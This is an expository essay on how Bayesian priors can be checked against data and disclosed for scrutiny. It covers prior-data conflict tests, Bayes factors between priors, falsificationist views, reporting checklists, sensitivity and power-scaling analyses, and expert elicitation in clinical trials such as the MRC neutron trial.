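Evans and Moshonov distinguish two ways a Bayesian model can fail. The sampling model fails if the data are surprising under every possible value of the unknown quantity. A prior-data conflict occurs if some values would make the data unsurprising, but the prior gives those values little or no probability. More data will eventually overcome a prior-data conflict, but they can't repair a wrong sampling model. Analysts should therefore check the sampling model first, because a prior over the parameters of a wrong model isn't worth checking.

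Their method relies on sufficient statistics. A summary T of the data is sufficient if the rest of the data contains no further information about θ, once T is known. If patients respond independently at a common rate, the number of recoveries is sufficient, because their order provides no information about the rate. The joint probability of the data and θ then splits into three factors:

p(x, θ) = p(x | T) × p(T) × p(θ | T)

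The factor p(x | T) is the same for every prior, so an analyst can use it to check the sampling model. The factor p(T) is the prior predictive distribution of the summary, and it is the right one to use when checking for a prior-data conflict. The last factor is the posterior.

Gelman and Hennig's example of 50 patients, with 20 failures, then 20 recoveries, then 10 failures, shows why the separation matters. Given 20 recoveries, the probability of so few switches is about one in a trillion under any prior for the recovery rate, so the sampling model fails. The number of recoveries doesn't conflict with a flat prior. The mistake was treating the patients as exchangeable, which a different beta prior would not have fixed. De Finetti used "prior" for both the judgment of exchangeability and the distribution over the recovery rate, so in his usage the check did find fault with a prior.

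Even the sufficient statistic can be surprising for reasons unrelated to the prior. Suppose a laboratory chooses between two instruments at random and very rarely picks one of them. A reading from that instrument is improbable, but only because the laboratory rarely uses it. Evans and Moshonov therefore compare the reading with what the prior predicted for the instrument that was used.

When a model has several unknown quantities, the check can also help locate a conflict. In another of their examples, 20 measurements average close to 0, but the average expected under the prior is near 50. The tail probability is 0.002 for the average and 0.48 for the spread of the measurements, so only the prior's location conflicts with the data.

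It is less clear what to do about a conflict. Evans and Moshonov think adjusting the prior just to remove it is hard to justify scientifically. They prefer to collect more data, or to see whether the conflict makes a practical difference by comparing the posterior with the one from a flat prior. In the Beta(5,20) example, the most probable rate is 0.39 with the original prior and 0.90 with the flat one, so the conflict matters a great deal. After n patients the gap between the two rates can't be larger than 23/(23+n), so 437 patients would guarantee that it is at most 0.05.

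### The subjectivist's answer to a failed check

Evans and Moshonov acknowledge that some people see no need to check a prior that states an investigator's beliefs, because a conflict with the data would not necessarily make them give it up. The researcher who measured 5 had said that such a result was very improbable, not impossible. If she really was certain of both normal distributions, 2.5 is the right estimate. Evans and Moshonov reply that a conflict is still worth knowing about, particularly if other people will use the results.

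A stronger objection is that improbable data alone don't discredit a hypothesis, so a Bayesian asks whether an alternative predicted the data better. According to the CBMS-MUM (2012) lecture slides, an analyst can't reject a model without an alternative. The slides recommend checks as an exploratory tool that can prompt a search for alternatives.

The researcher could have included an alternative from the start. Suppose she had given 99% of her belief to the original prior and 1% to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 5. The broader prior makes a measurement of 5 about 89 times as probable, so its weight rises from 1% to 47%. Her posterior mean is then 3.6 instead of 2.5, and her posterior standard deviation is 1.4 instead of 0.7. This posterior does reveal the conflict, because it is twice as wide and has a second group of plausible values near 5. So a subjectivist can get the benefit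 of a predictive check from Bayes's theorem alone if she thinks of the alternative beforehand, and Box's check is useful mainly when she hasn't.

*Using Prior Expansions for Prior-Data Conflict Checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2021) tests a prior against alternatives by treating it as one member of a larger family and calculating how quickly the probability of the data would rise if the analyst moved away from it. For the researcher, the family could be all normal priors with mean 0. If her measurement is x, the slope of the log probability as the standard deviation increases from 1 is x²/4 − ½. She expects this slope to be zero on average. A measurement of 1 gives a slope of −0.25, but a measurement of 5 gives 5.75, which is strong evidence that her prior was too narrow. Different families can show different kinds of conflict.

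The tail probability also depends on the rule for ending the study, which does not affect the posterior. Suppose a doctor with a flat prior sees one recovery among 100 patients. If she planned to treat exactly 100 patients, the tail probability is 1. If she planned to stop at the first recovery, which came with the hundredth patient, Evans and Moshonov's formula gives 0.01. Her posterior is Beta(2,100) in both cases. Evans and Moshonov explain that the second plan makes sense only if the recovery rate is above zero, whereas a flat prior gives positive probability to every interval around zero. A subjectivist can fairly object that the doctor had the same prior opinion and saw the same patients, so it is odd that her prior should pass under one plan and fail under the other.

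Frequentist critics say that data can't test a subjective prior. In *Continuing the discussion on truncation, Bayesian convergence and testing of priors*, a blog exchange that Mayo published, Matloff argues that a prior describes a distribution of θ, but there is only one θ, and nobody can estimate a distribution from a single value. Mayo agrees, adding that statisticians wouldn't reject a hypothesis from a sample of one.

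This is right about the shape of the prior but too strong about its location. Evans and Moshonov show that as the data accumulate, the tail probability for a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation s approaches

2 × [1 − Φ(|θ* − m|/s)]

where θ* is the true value. This is the probability that the prior gave to values at least as far from its center as the truth. If the true effect is 5, the researcher's prior gave that a probability of less than one in a million, and a single value is enough to make the prior look very bad. Whether it makes the prior *wrong* depends on what the prior was supposed to describe. If some process had really drawn θ from that distribution, a draw so far out would be strong evidence against the description. But a subjectivist doesn't think anyone drew θ from her prior.

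### Bayes factors between priors

Wagenmakers thinks that we can use data to assess a prior rigorously by comparing its predictions with those of a rival. He and Gronau demonstrated this on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, using an experiment by nine-year-old Emily Rosa.

Practitioners of therapeutic touch say they can feel a "human energy field" above a patient's skin. Emily asked them to put both hands through openings in a screen, palms up. She flipped a coin to choose which of their hands to hold her own above, and they had to guess which it was. In the first stage, 15 practitioners made 10 guesses each and got 70 of the 150 right, slightly fewer than the 75 expected by chance.

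Gronau and Wagenmakers compared a skeptic, who is certain that the success rate is one half, with three imaginary proponents. A conservative proponent thinks the rate is above one half but probably not by much. An optimistic proponent thinks a rate around 0.75 is likely. A Martian proponent considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. For simplicity, Gronau and Wagenmakers treated all 150 guesses as exchangeable, although practitioners might differ in ability.

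| Person | Prior for the success rate | Probability of 70 correct in 150 | Skeptic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | Exactly one half | 4.7% | |
| Conservative | Beta(10,10), above one half only | 0.94% | 5.0 |
| Martian | Beta(1,1) | 0.66% | 7.1 |
| Optimist | Beta(7,3), above one half only | 0.18% | 26.2 |

The skeptic's lead over each proponent is a Bayes factor, so dividing one lead by another compares two proponents directly. The conservative prior beat the optimistic one by a factor of 26.2/5.0, or about 5.2. Someone who had thought the two priors equally likely to be better would now give the conservative one a probability of 84%.

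The Martian did well against the optimist partly because, unlike the other two proponents, the Martian thought that practitioners might do worse than chance, as they did here. No believer in therapeutic touch would hold that opinion. If the Martian had also considered only success rates above one half, the skeptic's lead over the Martian would have been 17 instead of 7.1.

The statistician Christian Robert has argued against using Bayes factors to compare priors. Gronau and Wagenmakers report two of his objections. The first is that if both priors are continuous, their Bayes factor approaches a finite limit as the data grow, under fairly general conditions. With a large sample, only values very close to the true rate θ* fit the data, so the probability that each prior gave to the data depends on its density there. For two priors with densities p₁ and p₂, the Bayes factor approaches

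p₁(θ*) / p₂(θ*)

If practitioners are guessing, so that θ* is one half, the conservative prior's lead over the optimistic one will settle at about 6.5. It reached 5.3 after the first 150 guesses, and a million more would add little. The skeptic's lead over either prior would keep growing, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of guesses.

Gronau and Wagenmakers accept this limit on what the comparison can achieve. The limit is reasonable because both proponents allowed for rates just above one half and differed only in how much weight they gave them. No amount of data could refute either person over that difference.

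Robert also objects that an analyst who uses data to choose a prior, and then updates that prior on the same data, counts the evidence twice. Gronau and Wagenmakers agree that this would be a mistake, but say they only want to find out which prior predicted best "and leave it at that". An analyst can legitimately go further by mixing the two priors before the experiment, as the doctor did with her own prior and the optimist's, because updating the mixture counts the data only once.

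That answer works only for priors that someone held in advance. A prior that puts all its weight on a rate of 70/150 would have given the data 1.4 times the probability that even the skeptic's prior gave them, but anyone could write it down after seeing the results.

Bayes factors can also penalize features of a prior that barely affect the posterior. Suppose an experiment estimates an effect at 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. Two analysts use normal priors with mean 0, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 100. Both get a posterior mean of about 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, but the Bayes factor favors the narrower prior by 88 to 1. Gelman and Yao (2020) include the failure of Bayes factors with flat or weak priors in their list of holes in Bayesian statistics.

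Whether the 88 to 1 result is fair depends on what the second analyst meant by their prior. If they sincerely thought an effect of 50 or 100 was quite plausible, they predicted much worse than their colleague, and the Bayes factor measures this correctly. If they chose 100 only to let the data dominate, which is common, the Bayes factor is evidence against an opinion nobody held. Bayes factors are therefore a better test of sincere beliefs than of convenient defaults.

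Bayes factors also commit the analyst to one way of scoring predictions. The logarithm of a Bayes factor is the difference between two logarithmic scores, which heavily penalize a forecaster who gave a low probability to what happened. In *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, by Celeux, Jewson and colleagues (2017), Jewson warns that this score gives great importance to the tails of a distribution. An analyst who mainly needs good predictions outside the tails might prefer another score, which could favor a different prior.

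### Priors as part of a working model

Gelman and Shalizi's 2013 paper is the main statement of falsificationist Bayesianism. They treat the prior as part of a working model that they expect to be false in some respects, and they don't ask whether the prior is someone's belief.

They usually look for a model's faults with a posterior predictive check. The analyst fits the model, simulates many new datasets from it, and compares them with the real one. For the 50 patients, the analyst draws a recovery rate from the Beta(21,31) posterior, simulates 50 patients with that rate, counts the unbroken runs of identical results, and repeats. The real data had three runs. Fewer than one simulated dataset in a million has three or fewer, so the falsificationist drops exchangeability and tries something like a Markov chain. A subjectivist who was certain of exchangeability could not make that change.

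Posterior checks are worse at exposing a bad prior, because the posterior has moved toward the data. For the researcher who measured 5, the posterior predictive distribution of another measurement has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22. The tail probability of 5 is 0.04, a hundred times the value in Box's check.

Gelman and Shalizi presented their approach as a break with the "usual story" of Bayesian statistics, in which scientists learn only by moving probability between hypotheses. In a 2013 reply, Richard Morey, Jan-Willem Romeijn and Jeffrey Rouder agreed that Bayesians should check and revise their models, but argued that they can do so while keeping Bayesian updating as the central method of inference. On their view, a "humble" Bayesian knows that every posterior depends on a model, and uses checks to judge whether the model is good enough for the posterior to support conclusions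 about the world.

Gelman and Shalizi's position is easiest to accept if probabilities within a model are conditional on that model, as Sprenger proposed, and harder to reconcile with de Finetti's betting theory. But a commenter on Gelman's 2013 post *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)* thought that de Finetti's followers were closer to Gelman and Shalizi than to the usual account of Bayesian statistics. The commenter wrote that strict subjectivists apply probabilities only to observable quantities, often state them imprecisely, and treat posteriors and Bayes factors as auxiliary devices.

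A more basic problem for falsificationists is explaining what a prior means. The sampling model is a claim about how the data arise, so it is clear what being wrong would mean. Gelman and Hennig consider two ways of interpreting the prior on the model's parameters.

One way to read a prior is as a description of a population of parameter values. For example, the prior on a hospital's recovery rate could describe how the rates vary across 1,000 hospitals. Data from many hospitals could then show that the description is wrong. Matloff accepts this kind of prior, which statisticians call empirical Bayes, and considers the method frequentist. For a single new drug, though, the population is much harder to identify. Gelman and Hennig mention the "bold idealization" of treating all potential studies with statistically the same parameter as the population, even if their subjects are different, but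 they admit that any particular study is difficult to see as a random draw from it.

The other way is to treat the prior as a technical device, for instance one that stops estimates from taking extreme values when data are scarce. An analyst can then test the prior by how well it works, but the posterior no longer has a direct interpretation. The researcher's interval from 1.1 to 3.9 would not mean that anyone should be 95% sure the effect lies inside it. Analysts would have to justify the interval by showing how often such intervals contain the true value in repeated use.

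Falsificationists also have to choose what to check. Someone who simulated the 50 patients and compared only the number of recoveries would have found nothing wrong. Gelman and Hennig concede that the final model can depend on such choices, and that analysts therefore need to be more open about them. Mayo worries that after a failed check, an analyst could remove the misfit by changing the prior when the fault is in the sampling model. Evans and Moshonov's order of checking reduces that risk but can't rule it out, because a faulty sampling model may pass its checks when the sample is small.

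Robert, commenting in the same collection as Jewson, thought that Gelman and Hennig treated the falsificationist view too gently, and he didn't consider it a standard approach. But he also wants statisticians to stop believing that any model is true, and to be able to update both the prior and the sampling model when they don't suit the data. So although he objects to Bayes factors between priors, he doesn't think priors should be left alone.

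### What a failed test shows

Each of these tests checks something different, and none checks whether the analyst accurately reported a belief. A predictive check tests a forecast, and failure shows that the analyst had considered the result very improbable. A Bayes factor tests whether one prior predicted the data better than another, though even the better one may have predicted them badly. A posterior predictive check tests whether a working model can reproduce chosen features of the data.

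If the researcher sincerely held the prior with a standard deviation of 1, her report was true even though it failed Box's check. Suppose she held the same opinion but reported a standard deviation of 100 to look cautious. The tail probability for a measurement of 5 would be 0.96, so the false report would easily pass. To find out which prior she held, an analyst would have to question her about her beliefs, as in elicitation.

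A prior can also be tested without new data. In *What is a prior distribution* (2012), Gelman quotes Bill Jefferys, who argued that a subjective prior can be refuted because it must agree with the information its holder had. If the researcher knew of ten similar studies, all with effects between 4 and 6, her prior centered on 0 would be hard to defend even before she measured anything. Jefferys adds that the same information is usually compatible with a range of priors, so this test can exclude some priors but can't single out one.

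Other people can also apply this test, but only if they know what information she had. She could ignore the ten studies and still be coherent, so Jefferys is asking for more than de Finetti's theory requires, namely that a prior reflect the evidence as well as its holder's opinion.

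## What must be disclosed for others to judge a prior?

Jefferys's test is one reason to disclose the information behind a prior. Gelman and Hennig give another, calling it "vital" for subjectivists to explain how they arrive at their priors. Even if data can't refute a prior, readers can decide whether they share it and, if they don't, how much of the conclusion to accept.

A reader who sees only the posterior may not be able to tell what the data were. Suppose a doctor reports only a Beta(9,5) posterior for a treatment's success rate. The doctor could have started with a Beta(2,2) prior and seen 7 successes in 10 patients, or started with Beta(8,4) and seen 1 success in 2. If the doctor also reports the Beta(2,2) prior, a reader can subtract its parameters from the posterior's and recover the 7 successes and 3 failures. A pessimist with a Beta(2,18) prior can then update on the same data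 and get an expected rate of 0.30 instead of the doctor's 0.64.

That is enough for a reader who wants to replace the doctor's prior, but a reader deciding whether to adopt it also needs the doctor's reasons.

### Openness and the other virtues

Gelman and Hennig want statisticians to stop arguing about whether a method is objective or subjective and to consider seven virtues instead. They associate transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality with objectivity, and awareness of multiple perspectives and of context with subjectivity. They connect the seventh virtue, investigating whether a conclusion holds under other reasonable assumptions and with new data, to both.

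Subjectivist Bayesianism does well on this list for its honesty about personal points of view. It does badly on falsification, which Gelman and Hennig place under correspondence to reality. They also worry that people who hold one prior may find conclusions from another irrelevant. Openness helps, but they don't think it is enough, because agreement also requires arguments that other people can evaluate. For example, they object to researchers who set a number to 2.5 "just because that is our belief".

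Like Jefferys's test, a requirement to give reasons for a prior demands more than coherence. But without those reasons, a reader can do little more than agree or disagree with what someone believes. Knowing them lets the two find the premise on which they differ. A subjectivist can accept giving reasons as good practice without changing the theory.

Sprenger (2017), in *Comment on “Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics”*, agrees, writing that being open about subjective assumptions "opens up avenues for mutual criticism". He connects this with work by Helen Longino and other philosophers on the social side of objectivity. On that view, scientific judgments are trustworthy partly because people with other viewpoints can challenge them. Such criticism can't compel anyone to change a coherent prior, but people who have published their reasons for a prior will find it harder to ignore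 a good objection to those reasons.

### Notes on a drug trial

Gelman and Hennig's example comes from a project on a drug for vision problems. The fitting software kept reaching parameter values that made no scientific sense. The team knew roughly which values were plausible but had not put that knowledge into the model, so they wrote more informative priors and noted where each came from. All the priors in the table are normal distributions on the log scale.

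| Quantity | Center | Standard deviation | Reason in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visual acuity before treatment, divided by 50 | 0 | 0.2 | The average should be near 50, and the team was "pretty sure" it was between 40 and 60 |
| Ratio of two rate constants in the model | 3.7 | 0.5 | Values from the literature on the disease; the guess could easily be off by a factor of 1.6 |
| One of those rate constants | −5.8 | 0.8 | An earlier prior that came from the speed at which the disease naturally progresses |
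| A saturation parameter | 0 | 2.0 | "that's what we were given earlier" |

A critic can use this information to check the priors. The prior in the top row gives only a 69% probability that the average is between 40 and 60. If the team was 95% sure of that range, the standard deviation should have been about 0.1. According to the note, the 3.7 in the next row came from values of −2.1 and −5.9 for the two rate constants, but those differ by 3.8. The error is small relative to the standard deviation of 0.5, but nobody could have found it without the inputs.

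The "literature" consists of published trials of other drugs for the same disease, so a critic can look them up and argue about whether their patients were comparable. The last row contains no scientific reason, only the fact that the team inherited the number, so a critic can question that prior first if the results depend on it. The prior is at least very wide, with 95% of its probability between about 1/50 and 50.

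Gelman and Hennig call the note "painfully honest" and recommend it as a template, though not as an example of best practice. They admit that they had not yet thoroughly checked how much the results depended on the priors. They knew that the priors made a difference and that other reasonable ones might have very different practical implications. If so, they planned to document their choices more carefully and compare them with priors supported by other information. The comparison matters more, because better documentation would not make a fragile conclusion less fragile.

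### What a full record contains

An analyst who takes a prior from a formal elicitation has more to disclose, because a reader may disagree with the experts or with how the analyst used their answers.

| Part of the record | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| The experts' identities and interests, and how the analyst chose them | Whether the panel covers the range of informed opinion |
| The evidence the experts had seen | Whether they missed important studies, or had already seen the data that the analyst will use to update the prior |
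| The exact questions and any training | Whether the experts understood the quantity in the same way as the reader |
| Each expert's raw answers | How much the experts disagreed |
| The fitting method | Whether the distribution matches the answers, and which features came from the software |
| Feedback and revisions | Whether the experts saw what the distribution implied and accepted it |
| The pooling method and any weights | Whether one opinion dominated the result |
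| Dates | Whether the prior existed before the data |

The choice of experts is easy to overlook. Uttley, Falzon and colleagues (2026), in *Expert opinion in decision-making*, warn that the most visible or vocal people in a field may not represent the range of informed opinion. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework's *Elicitation Record*, a draft form for judgments about survival, has fields for the date and the start and end times, with separate fields for the experts' individual judgments, their revisions, the group's judgments, the fitting and feedback, and the distribution finally chosen.

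*Pain score distribution* (Watts, Hamoodi and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of a prior elicitation. The elicitation was done to plan a trial comparing replacement of the whole elbow joint with replacement of only one side, for fractures that surgeons can't repair. Seven named surgeons read a summary of the evidence and estimated the median pain score a year after each operation, on a scale from 0 (no pain) to 50. The article includes every surgeon's range, median and quartiles, the fitted curves, and the joint judgments the group made using the SHELF method.

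These details show what the final distributions don't. For the whole-joint replacement, six of the surgeons gave medians between 14 and 16 and the seventh gave 10. The group's distribution had a median of 13.6, lower than all six. The seventh surgeon may have had a persuasive argument, but the article doesn't include one. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, a systematic review, lists the experts' reasons among the things that analysts should report.

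The surgeons disagreed more about how much worse the pain would be after the partial replacement. One thought the difference would be at least 5 points, while two gave a median of 0. The group settled on a distribution with a median of 3.4, which doesn't show this disagreement. A reader who finds one surgeon's view more convincing can use that surgeon's prior instead.

The raw answers also show what must be a mistake. The group estimated the standard deviation of individual patients' scores after a whole-joint replacement, giving a median of 12, quartiles of 10 and 20, and an upper limit of 20. An upper quartile can't sensibly equal the upper limit, and the fitted distribution has a mean of 9, below the lower quartile. For the partial replacement, the group gave the same median and limits, and the fitted mean was 12. The error could affect the trial's size, because the number of patients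 needed is proportional to the sum of the two variances. With standard deviations of 9 and 12, a trial would enroll about 22% fewer patients than with 12 for both.

Disclosing the weights given to experts' priors can show that they were chosen for a poor reason. In the example trial in Penn's demonstration of bayprior, two clinicians' priors get equal weight because the clinicians are similarly senior. Cooke's panels give little reason to think that seniority identifies good judges, so a critic could ask for the clinicians to be tested with seed questions.

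### Checklists

Several groups have published lists of what to report. *Reporting guidelines for the use of expert judgement in model-based economic evaluations* (Iglesias Urrutia, Thompson and Rogowski, 2016) used a two-round Delphi process to develop criteria for health economics. Its 16 criteria for elicitation studies include how the analyst selected the experts, a copy of the questions, the pooling method, and both the individual and the pooled distributions. The list has no separate item for dates, the fitting method or feedback.

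Most Bayesian analyses don't involve a formal elicitation, and the general checklists put less emphasis on where a prior came from. *A tutorial on the what, why, and how of Bayesian analysis* uses the older ROBUST checklist for its example. Three of the checklist's seven items concern the prior: analysts should specify it, justify it, and report a sensitivity analysis.

*Improving Transparency and Replication in Bayesian Statistics* (Depaoli and van de Schoot, 2017) offers a ten-point checklist called WAMBS, for "When to worry and how to Avoid the Misuse of Bayesian Statistics". Four of its points concern priors. Analysts should check whether they understand their priors, whether other priors on the variances change the results, whether uninformative priors would, and whether the results are stable in a sensitivity analysis. Most of the others are about whether the computer's calculation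 worked.

Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, thinks that analysts must justify their priors as well as state them. He recommends a formal specification in mathematics or code, a prior predictive check, a sensitivity analysis, and a public copy of the data and code that runs on someone else's computer.

*WAMBS R Tutorial (using brms)*, by Smeets and van de Schoot, teaches the WAMBS checklist with an example that shows why the formal specification and the predictive check are useful. The model predicts how many months late people finish a PhD from their age and the square of their age. The prior for the coefficient of squared age is N(0, 10), where 10 is a variance. The software takes a standard deviation, so the value entered must be 3.16, and a reader who saw only "N(0, 10)" could easily mistake 10 for the standard deviation.

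The prior's implausible consequences are also easy to miss. For a 30-year-old, squared age is 900, so a standard deviation of 3.16 for the coefficient becomes about 2,850 months for the delay. The prior therefore gives roughly a one-in-three chance that the expected delay is more than 237 years above or below its center. The data on 333 people overwhelm this prior, but with less data it could have distorted the results. Kruschke's check, which simulates data from the prior, would reveal the problem immediately.

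### Trying other priors

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other priors to show how much the choice of prior affects the result. Even a complete description of the prior doesn't provide this information. The analysis can show people who don't share the analyst's opinion that they would still reach the same conclusion, or where they would reach a different one.

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with standard care and estimates a hazard ratio, which is the death rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. Analysts usually work with its logarithm, which is negative if the drug reduces deaths. The estimate is −0.30, meaning that the death rate is about 26% lower with the drug, and its standard error is 0.15. With a normal prior that has mean m and standard deviation s, the posterior is normal with

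variance = 1 / (1/s² + 1/0.15²)

mean = variance × (m/s² − 0.30/0.15²)

A skeptical prior is centered on no effect and makes large effects improbable, while an enthusiastic prior is centered on a benefit. Penn traces the common practice of reporting results under both priors to a 1994 paper by Spiegelhalter and colleagues.

| Prior | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Probability of benefit |
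|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | None | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.977 |
| Skeptical | 0 | 0.2 | −0.19 | 0.12 | 0.945 |
| Enthusiastic | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0.12 | 0.994 |

The skeptic is 95% sure beforehand that the hazard ratio is between 0.68 and 1.48. By the usual approximation, the standard error is 2 divided by the square root of the number of deaths, so the trial recorded about 178 deaths. The skeptic's prior is fairly strong, with the same weight as another trial with 100 deaths and no difference between the groups.

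All three people think the drug probably works. Whether their differences matter depends on the decision. If a hospital adopts the drug only when the probability of benefit is above 0.95, the skeptic would reject it and the other two would adopt it.

The analyst can also report the results for a range of priors. Any normal prior with a mean between −0.3 and 0 and a standard deviation of at least 0.2 gives a probability of benefit between 0.945 and 0.994. Readers whose priors fall in the reported range know roughly what to conclude, even if their exact prior isn't in the table.

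### Reversing the question

The analyst can also work backwards and ask how skeptical a person would have to be to reject the conclusion. For a prior centered on 0 with standard deviation s, the posterior mean lies this many posterior standard deviations below zero:

2 × s / √(s² + 0.15²)

The probability of benefit is 0.95 when the skeptic's prior for the log hazard ratio has a standard deviation, s, of about 0.22. A smaller s gives a lower probability, and a larger s gives a higher one. With s at 0.22, the skeptic is 95% sure before seeing the data that the hazard ratio is between 0.65 and 1.53, and the prior carries about as much information as a trial with 85 deaths.

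Readers can then ask whether they are that skeptical themselves, without having to trust the analyst's choice of prior. A cardiologist who has seen dozens of similar drugs fail may well be, while someone with little experience of such drugs probably isn't.

The answer depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is a probability of 0.975, a prior standard deviation below 0.74 is enough to bring the result under it. This includes people who think the drug could plausibly cut the death rate by three quarters or quadruple it, so nearly any skeptic would disagree with a claim that the probability exceeds 0.975.

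Kruschke recommends a similar calculation for Bayes factors. If the data favor a hypothesis by a factor of 10, its posterior probability reaches 0.95 only for people who gave it a prior probability of at least 0.655. He wants analysts to report that minimum along with the Bayes factor, so that readers can see whether their own priors meet it.

### Power-scaling

Refitting a complicated model with many priors can take a lot of time, and analysts may not know which priors to worry about. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose an automatic check that needs only one fit:

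1. The analyst fits the model and keeps the computer's random draws from the posterior.
2. The software raises the prior density to a power α close to 1. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. For a normal prior, the standard deviation s becomes s/√α, so a power of 2 turns 0.2 into 0.14.
3. Instead of refitting the model, the software gives each draw θ a weight of p(θ)^(α−1). If α is above 1, draws that the prior favors count for more.
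4. The software measures how quickly the weighted distribution moves away from the original as α changes. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest treating a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal distribution, this corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.
5. The software does the same with the likelihood, which imitates having more or less data.

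A posterior that is sensitive to changes in both the prior and the likelihood may indicate a prior-data conflict. If it is sensitive to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, this suggests that the data contain little information about the quantity being estimated. For example, if an event happens to about 1 person in 1,000 and a researcher observes 100 people without seeing it, the prior largely determines the estimate of the event's rate.

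Kallioinen and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts body fat from 13 simpler measurements, such as age, weight and wrist circumference. They gave all 13 coefficients the same normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates looked reasonable, but the coefficient for wrist circumference had a prior sensitivity of 0.12, while every other value was 0.03 or less. Wrist circumference varies much less than abdomen circumference, so its coefficient can sensibly be much larger, and the shared prior was pulling the estimate toward zero. With priors adjusted to the spread of each measurement, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the prior sensitivity fell to 0.00.

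Changing the priors was reasonable here because nobody had meant them to be informative. Kallioinen and colleagues caution that changing a prior that represents real knowledge may be wrong, and that analysts shouldn't keep adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. In the drug trial, doubling the power of the skeptical prior would move the posterior mean from −0.19 to −0.14, or about 0.4 posterior standard deviations. The software would probably flag this, but a skeptical prior is meant to influence the result.

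The check can also miss priors that matter. The enthusiastic prior has the same center as the data, so strengthening it doesn't move the posterior mean. Doubling its power reduces the posterior standard deviation by only 14%, which probably wouldn't trigger a warning, even though this prior raised the probability of benefit from 0.977 to 0.994. A flat prior never triggers a warning, because raising a constant to a power gives another constant. Power-scaling also can't shift a prior's center without changing its shape, so an analyst who doubts the center has to try other priors.

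### Who chooses the priors to try?

A sensitivity analysis is only as informative as the alternatives in it. Suppose the drug trial's analyst reports three priors centered on 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 5. The probabilities of benefit are 0.972, 0.976 and 0.977. The result looks very stable because all three priors are vague and none represents a real skeptic. Someone who expected the drug to be slightly harmful, with a prior mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, would get 0.90. The reverse analysis has the same weakness, because its boundary of 0.22 applies only to normal priors centered on 0.

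Testing every combination of prior settings is impossible except in very small models. Kruschke's example, which compares the ratings of two films, has 6 parameters whose priors are defined by 27 numbers. Trying only three values for each number would produce 7.6 trillion combinations. He advises analysts to choose changes to the prior that are relevant to the theory or that would answer a reasonable skeptic, and concedes that the choice is "crucial, yet can be controversial". His guidelines also assume that researchers honestly report all the relevant analyses they ran.

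An analyst can reduce this problem by asking a known critic to name a prior before the data arrive. Publishing enough for readers to run their own analysis helps even more. For the drug trial, the estimate and its standard error are enough, since anyone can put a different prior mean and standard deviation into the formulas. For Kruschke's films, readers would need the data and working code.

Readers may also disagree about assumptions that stay the same whichever of these priors is used. All the calculations for the drug trial treat the hazard ratio as constant over time. If the drug reduces deaths in the first year and increases them later, the skeptic and the enthusiast are both estimating a misleading average. To check for this, a reader would need to know when each patient died.

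## Does openness about priors work in practice?

Publishing a prior matters most when someone has to act on the result. In a drug trial, a company that hopes for approval may propose the prior, and a regulator has to decide whether the evidence is convincing. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, show how much can depend on the prior by reanalyzing a trial of two drugs, levamisole and fluorouracil, given after surgery for bowel cancer. After 192 deaths, patients without the drugs were dying about 1.5 times as fast as patients who took both. Because the drugs were toxic, inconvenient and expensive, Spiegelhalter and colleagues considered the treatment worthwhile only if the true ratio was at least 1.33.

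| Prior | Probability that the drugs reduce deaths | Probability that the treatment is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 99.7% | 78% |
| Enthusiastic | 99.9% | 74% |
| Skeptical | 98.5% | 35% |

All three priors lead to near certainty that the drugs work, but the skeptical prior leaves doubt about whether they work well enough. Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought this was a reason to continue the trial, and noted that European doctors had not adopted the treatment.

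### Opinions recorded before the results

The skeptical and enthusiastic priors in that reanalysis came from a formula, and the results were already public. The UK Medical Research Council had tried something closer to a real elicitation in a trial of high-energy neutrons for pelvic cancers. Researchers interviewed 10 clinicians and physicists in March 1988, before revealing any results. According to *External data required timely response by the Trial Steering-Data Monitoring Committee*, they used the roulette method.

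On average, the experts wanted neutrons to raise one-year survival from 50% to 61.5% before recommending them as routine treatment. They gave a probability of 26% to a benefit at least that large, 46% to a smaller one, and 28% to neutrons being worse than conventional photon radiotherapy. Spiegelhalter and colleagues turned these opinions into a normal prior with the weight of 48 imaginary deaths, 22 with neutrons and 26 with photons.

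Earlier randomized trials, which had used different doses, provided a second possible prior. In those trials combined, the odds of dying within a year were about half as high with photons as with neutrons. Spiegelhalter and colleagues gave this evidence as much weight as data containing 138 deaths.

At the interim analysis, after 59 deaths, the death rate was about 50% higher with neutrons, though the 95% interval ran from 9% lower to 150% higher.

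| Prior | Probability beforehand that neutrons are worse | Probability afterwards that neutrons are worse | Probability afterwards that neutrons are worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 experts | 28% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Earlier trials | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| Flat | None | 95% | 0.2% |

The investigators stopped enrolling patients, and a committee the council had set up to review the data ratified the decision. Every prior in the table supports stopping. Whether neutrons were harmful is less clear, because a reader who shares the experts' opinion should still give a 21% chance that they were not.

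The results matched the 28% minority view and the earlier trials, which suggests that the experts had given those trials too little weight. Their prior still passes Box's check, because the experts were unsure enough that it gave a probability of about 13% to a result this far from its center. If the researchers had recorded only the most popular opinion, nobody could have seen that some experts expected neutrons to do worse.

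### The CHART trials

The council then supported two trials of CHART (continuous hyperfractionated accelerated radiotherapy), one for head and neck cancers and the other for lung cancer. CHART patients receive three small doses a day for 12 days in a row, while conventional treatment is spread over several weeks.

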